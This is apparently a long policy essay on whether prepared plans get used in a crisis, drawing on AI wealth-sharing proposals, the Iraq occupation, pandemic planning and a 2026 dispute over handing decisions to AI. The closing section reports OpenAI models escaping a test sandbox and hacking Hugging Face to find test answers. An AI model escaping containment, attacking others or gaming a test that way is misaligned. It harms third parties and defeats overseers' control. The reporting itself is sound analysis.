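Proposals to spread AI wealth use the most familiar policy tools. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) sets out a commitment for AI companies to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their value. They would pay it in shares, and a national fund would hold those shares for every adult citizen. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2025 Congress created investment accounts for American children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 to 2028. None of this amounts to broad ownership of AI, but a legislature could expand existing accounts much faster than it could create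 new ones.

| Proposal | Available text | Official backing |
|---|---|---|
| Power-sharing between the US and China | Outlines in research papers | No known government sponsor |
| Rules on ownership of space resources | The Moon Agreement of 1979, the US-led Artemis Accords of 2020 and draft UN principles | Many governments, which disagree about ownership |
| Agreement before missions beyond the Solar System | An idea for a treaty clause | No known sponsor |
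| A promise by companies to share windfall profits | A detailed design from 2020 | No large AI company appears to have adopted it |
| A public fund that owns shares in companies | Altman's outline, with Alaska's fund as a model | Existing funds and accounts, set up for other reasons |

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The question of whether humanity should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI reached a wide audience in November 2026, though supporters of the idea did not choose how. On 25 November, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Altman both spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without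 naming Anthropic.

Amodei rejected the idea as well. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that he called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

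Softening up is supposed to establish early on the kind of distinction Amodei drew. Many cases fall between an AI driving a car and an AI governing a country, such as an AI system that rules on small insurance claims or one that checks whether two countries are keeping a treaty. The headline put all of them under "surrendering human free will", and within days several of the most powerful people in AI had publicly opposed that. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement between rival states, as one way to make promises credible. After November, an executive who backed a treaty clause of this kind would have to explain how it differed from surrendering free will.

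It's less clear that anyone changed their mind. Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic and had an obvious reason to present themselves as defenders of human control. They may have held the same views in October, but they had now stated them publicly, and reversing a public position often hurts leaders. The episode is also a poor test of planned exposure, because the idea came out through reports of what employees believed, with no draft that limited what AI could decide or let people take the power back.

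### Familiarity or backlash

The Moon Agreement is an older warning that proposing an idea early can also bring out its opponents early. The UN adopted it in 1979, decades before any company could mine the Moon. It calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to setting up an international system to govern mining once mining becomes feasible. The L5 Society, a small group of American enthusiasts for space settlement, lobbied hard against it. The United States never signed, and fewer than 20 countries have joined. More than 50 have since signed the Artemis Accords, which treat the extraction of space resources as compatible with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

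Deregulation seems to suggest the opposite. The 1962 bill failed completely but did the idea no visible harm. The idea's natural opponents, the regulated companies, were already organised, so an early defeat did little to strengthen them. But most people have no settled view on digital minds, and nobody yet has a large business that depends on denying such minds rights, so early publicity could create an opposition. Waiting is also risky, because companies that come to rely on billions of AI workers will have a strong interest in fighting any protection for them.

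Surveys could help to tell the two effects apart if researchers asked the same people the same questions before and after events such as the November dispute. The questions would need to cover support for specific measures as well as awareness. If people who had heard more about digital minds became more willing to accept a measure such as a ban on needless cruelty, that would be evidence of softening up. If their answers increasingly followed their party or favourite AI company, that would suggest that exposure was creating loyalties instead. An idea that the public associates only with Anthropic would be in a much weaker position than deregulation, which both Kennedy and Ford supported.

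An experiment could test more cleanly whether early exposure to a proposal causes people to favor it later. Researchers could randomly divide legislative staff into three groups, giving one a short briefing on the proposal, another the same briefing plus an attack on the proposal, and the third nothing. Several weeks later, all of them would read about an invented crisis and rate a list of possible responses. If both briefed groups rated the proposal higher than the third group did, early exposure would look worthwhile.

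The state bills offer a further test because their dates and sponsors are public. If there were a backlash, new bills would appear soon after prominent claims about AI welfare, and their sponsors would cite those claims. A steady trickle of bills modelled on Idaho's would suggest that legislators were copying one another. The bills' wording would also matter, since legislators who denied AI personhood but made an exception for cruelty rules would have heard the argument for AI welfare and accepted part of it.

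Until someone collects such evidence, the case for early exposure is stronger for proposals that resemble something governments already do, such as duties on companies, limits on design and conditional rules for space resources. These can go to specialists and legislative staff now. Proposals to grant AI legal personhood or give superintelligent systems authority over people are much riskier to publicise. A public defeat could lose them support they may need later, and it could also harm modest proposals by the same authors.

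## Why the Future of Iraq Project was set aside

Once an idea is acceptable, someone still has to get it to the people who will decide, in a form they can use. The Future of Iraq Project, which the US State Department ran in 2002 and 2003, failed at this step. Its experts foresaw several of the worst problems of the occupation. But two months before the invasion, President Bush gave the Defense Department control of postwar planning, and its officials made little use of the project's work.

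### Seventeen working groups

In October 2001, State Department officials began planning for an Iraq without Saddam Hussein, according to *New State Department Releases on the "Future of Iraq" Project* (Hassen, 2006). The guide covers records that the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Secretary of State Colin Powell approved the project in February 2002. Thomas Warrick, an official in the department's Near East bureau, ran it, and Congress approved $5 million for it.

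According to *After Saddam* (2008), a study of the war by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, the project was meant to identify the problems that would follow Saddam's removal and to prepare Iraqis who might serve in a new government. Warrick's team set up 17 working groups on subjects from oil and public finance to the courts and the press, and 14 of them met. More than 200 Iraqi lawyers, engineers, doctors and other experts, mostly exiles, took part in 33 meetings between July 2002 and April 2003. They sat at the main table, and American officials from other agencies sat behind them to show that Iraqis were leading the discussion.

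The groups' papers fill 13 volumes, which Hassen puts at 1,200 pages and RAND at more than 2,000. Their quality varied greatly. The group on transitional justice wrote over 200 pages and drafted laws for putting Saddam on trial. The education group wrote six pages, and the group on refugees never met. The organisers had expected uneven results and considered the meetings as important as the papers. Some participants later joined the Iraqi government.

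### How the Defense Department took over

Many State Department officials had wanted to strengthen sanctions on Iraq before threatening to overthrow its government, and senior people elsewhere in the administration concluded that the department opposed the war. RAND reports that Defense officials suspected that State's criticism was an attempt to undermine their policy. Warrick's team could not formally brief other agencies on the project until October 2002, reportedly because of concern that the agencies would dismiss it as another such attempt.

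The State Department was also a weak advocate for its own work. Representatives from its bureaus contradicted one another at planning meetings. According to *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history of the reconstruction by the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, neither Powell nor his deputy used the project's reports to press for more detailed planning. Ryan Crocker, the senior official who had received Warrick's first outline, said he never felt that anyone had connected the project to the real planning.

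Bush apparently decided in October 2002 that the Defense Department should run postwar Iraq, because splitting the job among several agencies and countries had gone badly in Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered a planning office on 18 October but cancelled the order within days. Douglas Feith, his under secretary for policy, later learned that Bush did not want visible preparations for an occupation while diplomats were still trying to avoid a war.

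On 20 January 2003, Bush issued National Security Presidential Directive 24, which gave the Defense Department responsibility for postwar Iraq and finally created an office to manage it, the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA). Powell agreed to the transfer because the State Department did not have enough people to run a country 8,000 miles away. Rumsfeld chose Jay Garner, a retired general who had led a relief operation in northern Iraq in 1991, to lead ORHA.

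Feith told Garner that other agencies had already done the planning and that Garner's job was to fit their plans together, but nobody gave him the plans. At first he had no staff, desk or telephone. He did not learn of Feith's own postwar planning unit until just before the invasion, when an aide came across it by chance.

Garner learned of the Future of Iraq Project in much the same way. On 21 and 22 February he brought together several hundred officials to rehearse the occupation, and he noticed Warrick asking good questions. Garner hired him on the spot, but within about two weeks Rumsfeld told him to remove Warrick and Meghan O'Sullivan, another State Department official. Rumsfeld later let O'Sullivan return, but not Warrick. The Defense Department's objections extended well beyond Warrick. It also held up seven ambassadors whom Garner had requested from State, including three Middle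 East experts.

RAND's researchers think ORHA might well have based some of its plans on the project if Warrick had stayed. Without him, ORHA's planners barely knew what the 13 volumes contained. ORHA left for Kuwait on 16 March with only about a dozen Arabic speakers on the plane, and Garner reached Baghdad on 21 April. Within days Rumsfeld told him that a former diplomat, Paul Bremer, would take over. Bremer arrived on 12 May to lead a new occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), which was the second transfer of responsibility for postwar Iraq in under four months.

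### Looting, the army and the civil service

The transitional justice group warned in a March 2003 report that criminals might use the period just after the regime fell for "killing, plunder, looting". Another group recommended rapidly reforming the police and training new officers. At Garner's rehearsal, a Justice Department official proposed sending 5,000 international police advisers. Nobody made plans to do so, and the department initially sent six.

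When Baghdad fell, the coalition had about 25,000 soldiers in a city of six million. They had no orders to stop the looting, and their commander, David McKiernan, refused to let them shoot looters, who included women and children. Looters did billions of dollars of damage and gutted most of the ministries that ORHA had expected to reopen under new management. The Oil Ministry escaped the worst because troops guarded it from the day they entered the city. With more soldiers or different orders, the coalition could probably have saved other buildings too.

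The project's organisers asked the defence group to plan how the army could become a non-political force that would help rebuild the country. The group on democratic principles warned that former members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party, especially soldiers, might "present a destabilizing element" if they had no work. President Bush received similar advice from staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president. They recommended keeping regular army units in their barracks and using them for reconstruction. On 12 March Feith told Bush that the coalition would not demobilise the army.

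Ten weeks later Bremer dissolved the Iraqi army, along with the rest of Saddam's armed forces, and put about 500,000 men out of work. Powell heard of the order the day before Bremer issued it. Walt Slocombe, the adviser who drafted it, argued that the army had already dissolved when its soldiers went home, and that Kurdish and Shia leaders objected to bringing it back. Some American commanders replied that the soldiers were waiting for instructions, and that the commanders had already started to reassemble units. David Petraeus, who commanded a division in northern Iraq, thought the order created at least tens of thousands of new enemies. After riots in several cities, Bremer agreed to pay the former soldiers.

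Delivering the project's papers to the right people would probably not have prevented this decision. The president had already accepted the same advice, but the CPA did the opposite with the Pentagon's approval.

The project gave less clear advice on the civil service. The democratic principles group wanted to remove the Ba'ath Party from "all facets of Iraqi life" but also to keep the existing administration, because it held society together. This advice could have been quoted for or against Bremer's order of 16 May, which banned the party's top four ranks from public employment. The order also dismissed every full party member from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals, although Bremer could make exceptions. The National Security Council staff had recommended removing about 25,000 party members, but only after officials had checked individual records.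 Ricardo Sanchez, who soon took command of coalition forces, said the order took away the country's ability to govern itself.

### A plan or a set of discussion papers

After Baghdad fell, one senior CPA official called the study "our bible". Hassen also credits the study with predicting several of the occupation's problems, including the need to restore electricity quickly. In the month after the invasion, power production fell to less than a fifth of its prewar level.

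Others thought the project could never have guided an occupation. David Kay, who later led the search for Iraqi weapons, said it was not something you could hand to a task force to carry out. Paul Hughes, an army colonel who worked for Garner, found it useful as background but thought it had no chance of influencing events. Feith reportedly dismissed it as "a bunch of concept papers".

These descriptions are compatible. RAND's researchers agree that the project produced no plan, because its papers did not put tasks in order or say who should do them. But they think planners could have built one from its findings. SIGIR calls the reports the most rigorous assessment the government made before the war, though not an operational plan. It considers the transitional justice papers close to an operational plan for the legal system, but finds only general recommendations in the public health papers.

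The project's foresight is also easy to exaggerate, because its 13 volumes cover so much that a reader can find a prediction to match almost any outcome. The economics group called oil the most promising policy for the day after the regime fell, but three years later Iraq was still producing less oil than before the war.

The lack of an operational plan was probably not the main problem, since officials made no more use of documents that came closer to one. Conrad Crane and Andrew Terrill of the Army War College led a study that listed 135 tasks for an occupation, arranged them in four phases and marked 35 as critical for the military. Two dozen officials reviewed the findings in December 2002. RAND calls the study's list the most comprehensive set of postwar tasks produced inside or outside the government. But the administration continued to assume that the Iraqi police and army would keep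 order.

Distrust of the State Department can't be the whole explanation either. In October 2002 Rumsfeld and his advisers wrote a memo listing 29 disasters that might follow an invasion, including fighting between Sunnis, Shia and Kurds, and shared it with the president. Rumsfeld's own department would run the occupation, and the memo was much shorter than the project's 13 volumes, but it had little visible effect on the plan.

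The Treasury did use the project. Its officials brought in some of the Iraqi participants to help plan how to prevent a collapse of Iraq's currency and banks. They decided to pay civil servants and pensioners out of frozen Iraqi assets, and Bush signed the necessary order on the day the war began. SIGIR judges that the Treasury carried out its financial plan successfully. The Treasury had clear responsibility for the task and a source of money. Its work also didn't depend on settling the argument over how long the occupation would last, since Iraq would need a working currency whether the Americans stayed for three months or ten years.

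### Early signs of a failed handover

Five weaknesses kept the project from influencing the occupation, and each was visible before the invasion.

Distrust of the project's author, the State Department, was the earliest problem to appear. In spring 2002, department officials wanted a neutral outside body, the Middle East Institute, to sponsor the project. Senior officials objected, reportedly because the institute's president had criticised the administration's Middle East policy and because some exile politicians feared losing influence. The long wait for permission to brief other agencies was a second sign of distrust. If the agency that will make the decision refuses briefings or turns away the author's staff, better arguments from the same author probably won't help. In that case, the proposal's government sponsor should come from inside that agency and, ideally, help write the proposal.

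The project also had no owner with the authority to carry it out. Planners can check for this problem by asking several officials who will be in charge on the first day. Officials asked in January 2003 would have given different answers, because the military had set up a second postwar headquarters, Task Force IV, just as Rumsfeld was recruiting Garner. Its commander, Steven Hawkins, thought his group would run much of the occupation, but the group broke up by the end of March. No office took responsibility for the many gigabytes of documents it had produced. A plan for an AI emergency could disappear the same way if a science ministry wrote it and the defence ministry took charge in the first week. The planners should find out who would take over in a crisis and give that office a copy, along with someone who can explain it.

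The refusal of small requests was a sign that the planners would not get money and staff. Garner asked for $28 million to start work on the courts, local news media, food, refugees and energy, and says he never received any of it. When he told Rumsfeld that rebuilding Iraq would cost billions of dollars, Rumsfeld answered that the United States was not going to spend even one billion. Congress approved nearly $50 billion over the next five years. Hawkins had to collect notepads from the display tables at a trade show because his command would not supply them. Officials can praise a plan without committing anything to it, so a planner learns more about their support by asking for one full-time employee or a small budget.

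The documents were too long for the people who needed them. Shortly before the invasion, Warrick briefed the White House committee that coordinated planning for Iraq. SIGIR reports that he could not reduce the material to slides the members could absorb, and that he did not ask them to decide anything. He produced an edited volume only after the war had begun. Authors can check for this problem months ahead by showing the proposal to an official who has never seen it and asking, after ten minutes, what he or she would have to approve first. If the official cannot answer, the proposal needs a one-page list of decisions, each with a deadline and the name of the person responsible.

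The clash with the war plan probably did the most harm, because it made the other advice seem unnecessary. In notes for a meeting in November 2001, which the National Security Archive later published, Rumsfeld reminded himself to have ideas ready about who would rule Iraq. He already favoured a quick transfer of power to Iraqis. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, expected to have fewer than 30,000 troops in the country by August 2003. But at a working group meeting in September 2002, many of the Iraqis had said that the Americans should prepare to stay for five to ten years. Accepting their advice would have meant reopening the war plan, which few officials wanted to do.

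A planner can detect this kind of conflict by comparing the numbers in the two plans, especially for duration, staffing and cost. If they differ widely, the planner has to either persuade leaders to change the main plan or write a version of the proposal that works within it. The Iraqis could have proposed guarding twenty important buildings in Baghdad with the troops already going there. That would have left most of the occupation's problems unsolved, but Rumsfeld could have agreed to it without giving up his belief in a short war.

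## What happened to pandemic plans when COVID-19 struck

The Iraq experts' papers barely reached the people who ran the occupation, but the health department that wrote Britain's national pandemic strategy was also due to lead the response. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Yet ministers dropped the strategy almost as soon as COVID-19 arrived, because it didn't fit the pandemic they faced.

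### Britain's influenza strategy

The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in 2011, after a review of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. It was the only pandemic strategy covering the whole country, and nobody updated it before 2020. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19, concludes in her *Module 1 report* (2024) that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

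The strategy assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that would mean about 837,500 deaths. Planners were asked to be ready to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths within 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in three weeks. Being "prepared" therefore meant being able to manage deaths on this scale, with little thought given to preventing them.

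The UK's pandemic plan was based on the belief that nobody could contain a new virus abroad or stop it at the border. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. The plan did not discuss suppression, which means restricting contact so severely that infections start to fall. The Treasury had no plan for an economy in which most people had to stay at home, so it had to devise its support for wages and businesses during the crisis.

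Officials thought that a country ready for flu would be "ready for anything". The strategy even mentions that it could be adapted for SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002–03. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that planning for flu was a much smaller mistake than planning to deal with a disaster instead of preventing it. He had an obvious interest in blaming a document he had inherited, and Hallett holds him partly responsible for not fixing it. But he is probably right, because a flu as deadly as the one in the strategy would have put ministers under the same pressure to stop it, and they would have had no plan for doing so.

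Britain had a programme, separate from its flu strategy, for dangerous infections such as Ebola and MERS, another coronavirus disease. Its staff isolated patients and traced their contacts, but only in small numbers. England's four new treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total. No one had planned to use these methods on the scale of the flu strategy, as COVID-19 required.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

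Officials had nearly discovered this gap in February 2016, when they rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It did not complete the briefing or the planning for quarantine, and the Local Government Association learned of the exercise only in 2022.

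Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger, with more than 950 people spending three days responding to an imaginary flu pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, so participants could not practise stopping the outbreak early. They concluded that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic, and the organisers drew up 22 detailed lessons.

Ministers discussed pandemic flu the following February and asked officials to consider more radical ways of slowing transmission, including encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home. Officials left this out of the work plan they wrote two months later. The board in charge of the work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while civil servants prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still unfinished.

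The Brexit preparations are only part of the explanation, because the board was already going to miss its deadline. They also helped in some ways. Former ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response, and it had built up stocks of critical medicines.

### The parts Britain used

The board had finished one important task, drafting an emergency law. The version dated 21 January 2020, which the inquiry published as *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020), has clauses on registering extra health workers, closing schools and reducing the paperwork after a death. In a memo released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials said they were building on this work because a new contagious disease of this type would need much the same legal changes as a flu pandemic.

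Cabinet Office officials Hammond and Sweeney (2020) wrote in *Covid-19* on 9 March that the health department was preparing a fast-tracked bill. The Coronavirus Act became law 16 days later, according to the UK government. The explanatory notes to the *Coronavirus Act 2020* list several aims that match those of the flu draft, such as increasing the health workforce and managing the dead with dignity. Any severe pandemic fills hospitals and keeps staff at home, so the draft was useful even though it was written for a different virus.

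The draft's table of contents includes no power to ban gatherings or confine healthy people to their homes. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that scientists and officials had devised lockdown "in real time", without guidelines on when to use it. But ministers lawfully imposed it in England using a general power in the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which Parliament had broadened in 2008.

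Britain's standing arrangements for scientific advice also worked at first. According to Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met on 22 January 2020. SAGE was meant for short emergencies, but it met 105 times over two years and drew on more than 350 scientists. But in March the government set up new ministerial groups, and for about two months it was unclear how the scientists' advice reached them.

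Ministers acted slowly even though scientists were ready. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. According to The Doctor, a magazine of the British Medical Association, the prime minister did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's crisis committee, until 2 March. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that "misleading assurances" from the health department and the widespread belief that Britain was well prepared made the delay worse. An inadequate plan can therefore be worse than none if it persuades leaders that they have time. The inquiry estimated that an earlier lockdown could have saved more than 20,000 lives. It also concluded, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), that lockdowns became inevitable only because of what the four governments had done and failed to do.

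### The American playbook and Crimson Contagion

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, staff at the US National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases, which listed new coronaviruses among the threats. For each stage of an outbreak, it set out the questions to ask, the decisions to make and the agencies responsible. Early on, officials were to check whether health workers had enough protective equipment and, if not, decide whether to release supplies from the national stockpile.

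Obama administration officials briefed their successors on the playbook in 2017, but it never became formal policy. In 2018 the White House merged its global health security office into a larger one, and the head of the global health security office left. When Politico published the playbook in March 2020, a Trump administration official said it was dated and that newer plans had replaced it. There is little sign that senior officials used it during the first two months of the outbreak.

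The health department had also run a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. In the scenario, a new flu spread from China, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with twelve states. A draft report from that October describes confusion over which agency was in charge, a lack of money for the response and too little domestic production of protective equipment.

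All three problems returned within months. Leadership of the real response passed from the health department to a task force under the vice president, and in March the emergency management agency, FEMA, took over much of the coordination. The government had released about 85 million high-grade masks from its stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 it had roughly 12 million usable masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year.

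Federal officials did use one existing plan, their influenza crisis plan. On 13 March they issued a version adapted for COVID-19, warning that the pandemic could last 18 months or longer. It came too late to help with the decisions of January and February.

### Preparedness scores and deaths

Britain and the United States could be unlucky exceptions, so researchers have looked for a pattern across many countries. Most use the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In the first edition, published in October 2019, the United States came first and Britain second.

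Early in the pandemic, countries rated as better prepared had, if anything, slightly more reported COVID-19 deaths per person. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* compared preparedness scores with reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. It found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. By 2022, the Global Health Security index had failed most published tests of this kind, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

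*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the result for major EU countries and Britain depended on the date. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) used worldwide estimates that include unreported deaths and adjusted them for age and national income.

| Analysis | Deaths compared | Result for countries with higher scores |
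|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt, early in the pandemic | Reported deaths per person | More deaths (correlation +0.52) |
| Goldschmidt, end of 2020 | Reported deaths per person | No correlation |
| Goldschmidt, July 2021 | Reported deaths per person | Fewer deaths (correlation −0.55) |
| Ledesma and colleagues, first 100 days | Estimated deaths, adjusted for age | 15.7% fewer deaths for each 10% rise in score |
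| Ledesma and colleagues, first 300 days | Estimated deaths, adjusted for age | 10.3% fewer deaths for each 10% rise in score, but possibly no difference |

In Europe, travel probably explains much of the change over time. The virus first reached large, well-connected countries such as Italy and Britain, which tend to have high scores. Later waves hit eastern Europe hard.

Under-reporting distorts worldwide comparisons much more. Ledesma and colleagues estimate that in 2020 and 2021, high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths, compared with 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. At those rates, if 1,000 people per million died in a rich country and 3,000 per million in a poor one, the official figures would be about 750 and 270, and the rich country would appear to have almost three times as many deaths per million as the poor one. Age also distorts comparisons. About 80% of deaths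 worldwide were among people aged 60 or over, so a country with an old population could respond well and still lose a larger share of its people than a young country that did little.

The corrected results modestly favour preparedness. They rely on modelled deaths, and the main analysis uses the 2021 edition of the index, so some countries may have raised their scores by building laboratories after the pandemic began. One co-author works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022. They also adjusted for age, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. The index measures a country's capabilities, which its leaders may use too late or not at all.

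### Preparation that paid off

South Korea's MERS outbreak in 2015 killed 38 people and exposed a shortage of tests. The country then created an emergency procedure for approving new ones, expanded its isolation facilities and built a network of public and private laboratories. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed COVID-19 cases, health officials met about 20 companies at Seoul's main railway station, asked them to develop tests and promised quick approval. Officials approved the first test a week later. Fewer than 1,000 South Koreans died of COVID-19 in 2020, in a population of 52 million.

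After suffering badly from SARS in 2003, Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019 its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for symptoms. They soon restricted travel, linked health insurance records to immigration data so that doctors could see where patients had been, and quarantined people who might have been exposed. Taiwan reported seven deaths in 2020. But in 2022, after the more infectious Omicron variant arrived, more than 10,000 people died, many of them old and unvaccinated. The post-SARS measures had given Taiwan two years to vaccinate its population, but some people did not accept the vaccine.

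Vaccine researchers had a head start too. By 2017, scientists working on MERS had found a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best immune response. The US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna were planning to rehearse a rapid vaccine project on Nipah, an unrelated virus. When Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020, the researchers applied the MERS method to it, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The earlier work was useful because the method could be applied to a whole family of viruses.

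#### How distancing became official guidance

School closures in the United States came from an idea that most experts had once dismissed. In 2005 President George W. Bush, who had been reading a history of the 1918 flu, ordered a national pandemic strategy. Two doctors working on it, Richard Hatchett and Carter Mecher, wanted to know what people could do before a vaccine existed. Computer models suggested that closing schools early would slow a flu pandemic considerably. Hatchett, Mecher and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch then compared American cities in 1918 and found that peak death rates were about half as high in cities that introduced several measures early as in cities that did not.

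In February 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended responding to a severe pandemic by closing schools for up to 12 weeks, cancelling large gatherings and encouraging people to work from home. Some leading public health experts had objected that the evidence for these measures was thin and the social harm would be great. When COVID-19 struck in 2020, nearly every American public school closed within a few weeks.

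Officials clearly used the pandemic plans, but the plans fit COVID-19 poorly, and the mismatch did harm. Planners had focused on schools because children spread flu easily. COVID-19 was far less dangerous to children than to older people, and many schools stayed closed for much longer than 12 weeks, which badly set back pupils' learning. Governors also went beyond the guidance by ordering healthy adults to stay at home. Officials had a ready-made plan for closing schools but much less guidance on when to reopen them.

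### Separating the causes of failure

Planning for the wrong disease explains less than Hallett's phrase suggests. The American playbook covered coronaviruses but made little visible difference, and participants in the Cygnus exercise couldn't cope even with flu, the disease Britain had planned for. The choice of flu probably did most harm by making containment look hopeless. Flu passes from one person to the next in two or three days, which leaves contact tracers very little time, but early COVID-19 took about twice as long.

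A lack of money explains the empty mask stockpile and some of the missing laboratory capacity. But cheap work, such as the briefing on South Korea that one official could probably have written in a few weeks, also went undone, because nobody had that job and no minister was checking.

Leaders in London and Washington responded too slowly, but better leaders would still have lacked some of the means to act. A prime minister who demanded mass testing in early February would have found that Public Health England had never planned to provide it. Preparation and leadership depended on each other, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the deaths was due to failures in each.

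Chatham House puts more weight on weak international bodies. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not make governments follow its advice. Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures, China imposed strict controls on movement, and New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus. Governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another. The pandemic agreement that countries later adopted still lacks binding commitments on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness. A stronger WHO might have made vaccine distribution much fairer. But the WHO's weakness can't explain why South Korea began mass testing so much sooner than Britain, since both countries were dealing with the same WHO.

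### Why legal powers and routines carried over better

The preparations that helped most in 2020 included general legal powers, such as South Korea's test approvals and Britain's public health law, and routines that people had practised, such as Taiwan's border checks. The details of a plan written for a particular scenario may be useless if something else happens, but a general power can be granted without specifying the cause of the emergency. Staff who trace contacts in small outbreaks every year notice when a method stops working, whereas nobody had a reason to discover the faults in Britain's strategy until 2020.

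For AI, this suggests that a law letting a regulator demand a company's records after any serious incident would be more useful than a detailed plan for one kind of rogue system. The regulator could use that power after a cyberattack, an attempted coup or a laboratory accident.

Having emergency powers did not always help, however. The United States already had a law for approving tests in an emergency, but in February 2020 that law slowed testing down. Once the government had declared an emergency, hospital laboratories needed permission to use tests they had developed themselves. The CDC's test had a faulty component, and regulators did not relax the rule until 29 February. South Korean officials had a similar power, but they used it to bring in companies, and they had a recent failure to learn from.

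Britain also had a broad emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but chose not to use it. The Law Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation* points out that Parliament had considered pandemics when it passed the act, and asks why ministers wanted a new one. One likely reason is that regulations under the 2004 act lapse after 30 days and need Parliament's approval within a week. Safeguards that make an emergency power acceptable before a crisis can lead ministers to seek a different power during one.

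The international rules on disease outbreaks are a third counter-example. Governments rewrote them in 2005 after SARS, and WHO officials had declared several emergencies under them before 2020. The officials had a legal text and practice in using it, but they could not enforce their recommendations.

Officials did use some existing written plans for COVID-19, including Britain's flu bill and the American guidance on distancing. Both contained specific measures for problems that many pandemics cause, which officials could use without accepting the rest of the scenario. The better distinction may therefore be between preparations that officials can use in parts and those that depend on one prediction of what will happen.

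Recent experience could also explain much of the difference. Deadly outbreaks had frightened South Korea and Taiwan into adopting their powers and routines, and memories of those outbreaks also made leaders act early and citizens cooperate. A government that copied their laws without that experience might not get the same results. Most governments have not yet faced a serious AI emergency, so their officials would have to practice through exercises, with someone responsible for acting on the findings.

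## What became of prepared AI bills after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 American legislators faced an emergency much smaller than COVID-19 when AI models made by OpenAI escaped from a test and hacked another company. Two members of the House of Representatives already had a draft bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but it was still in committee at the end of November.

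### Ten days in July

The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in a "sandbox", a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, the models got out around 9 July, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and attacked its systems from 11 to 13 July. Covino and colleagues call this the first known case in which an AI system acted against its developer's intentions, picked a target and carried out a whole attack by itself.

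The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder got into some internal datasets and credentials but apparently did not tamper with any public models. Hugging Face did not yet know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July and announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

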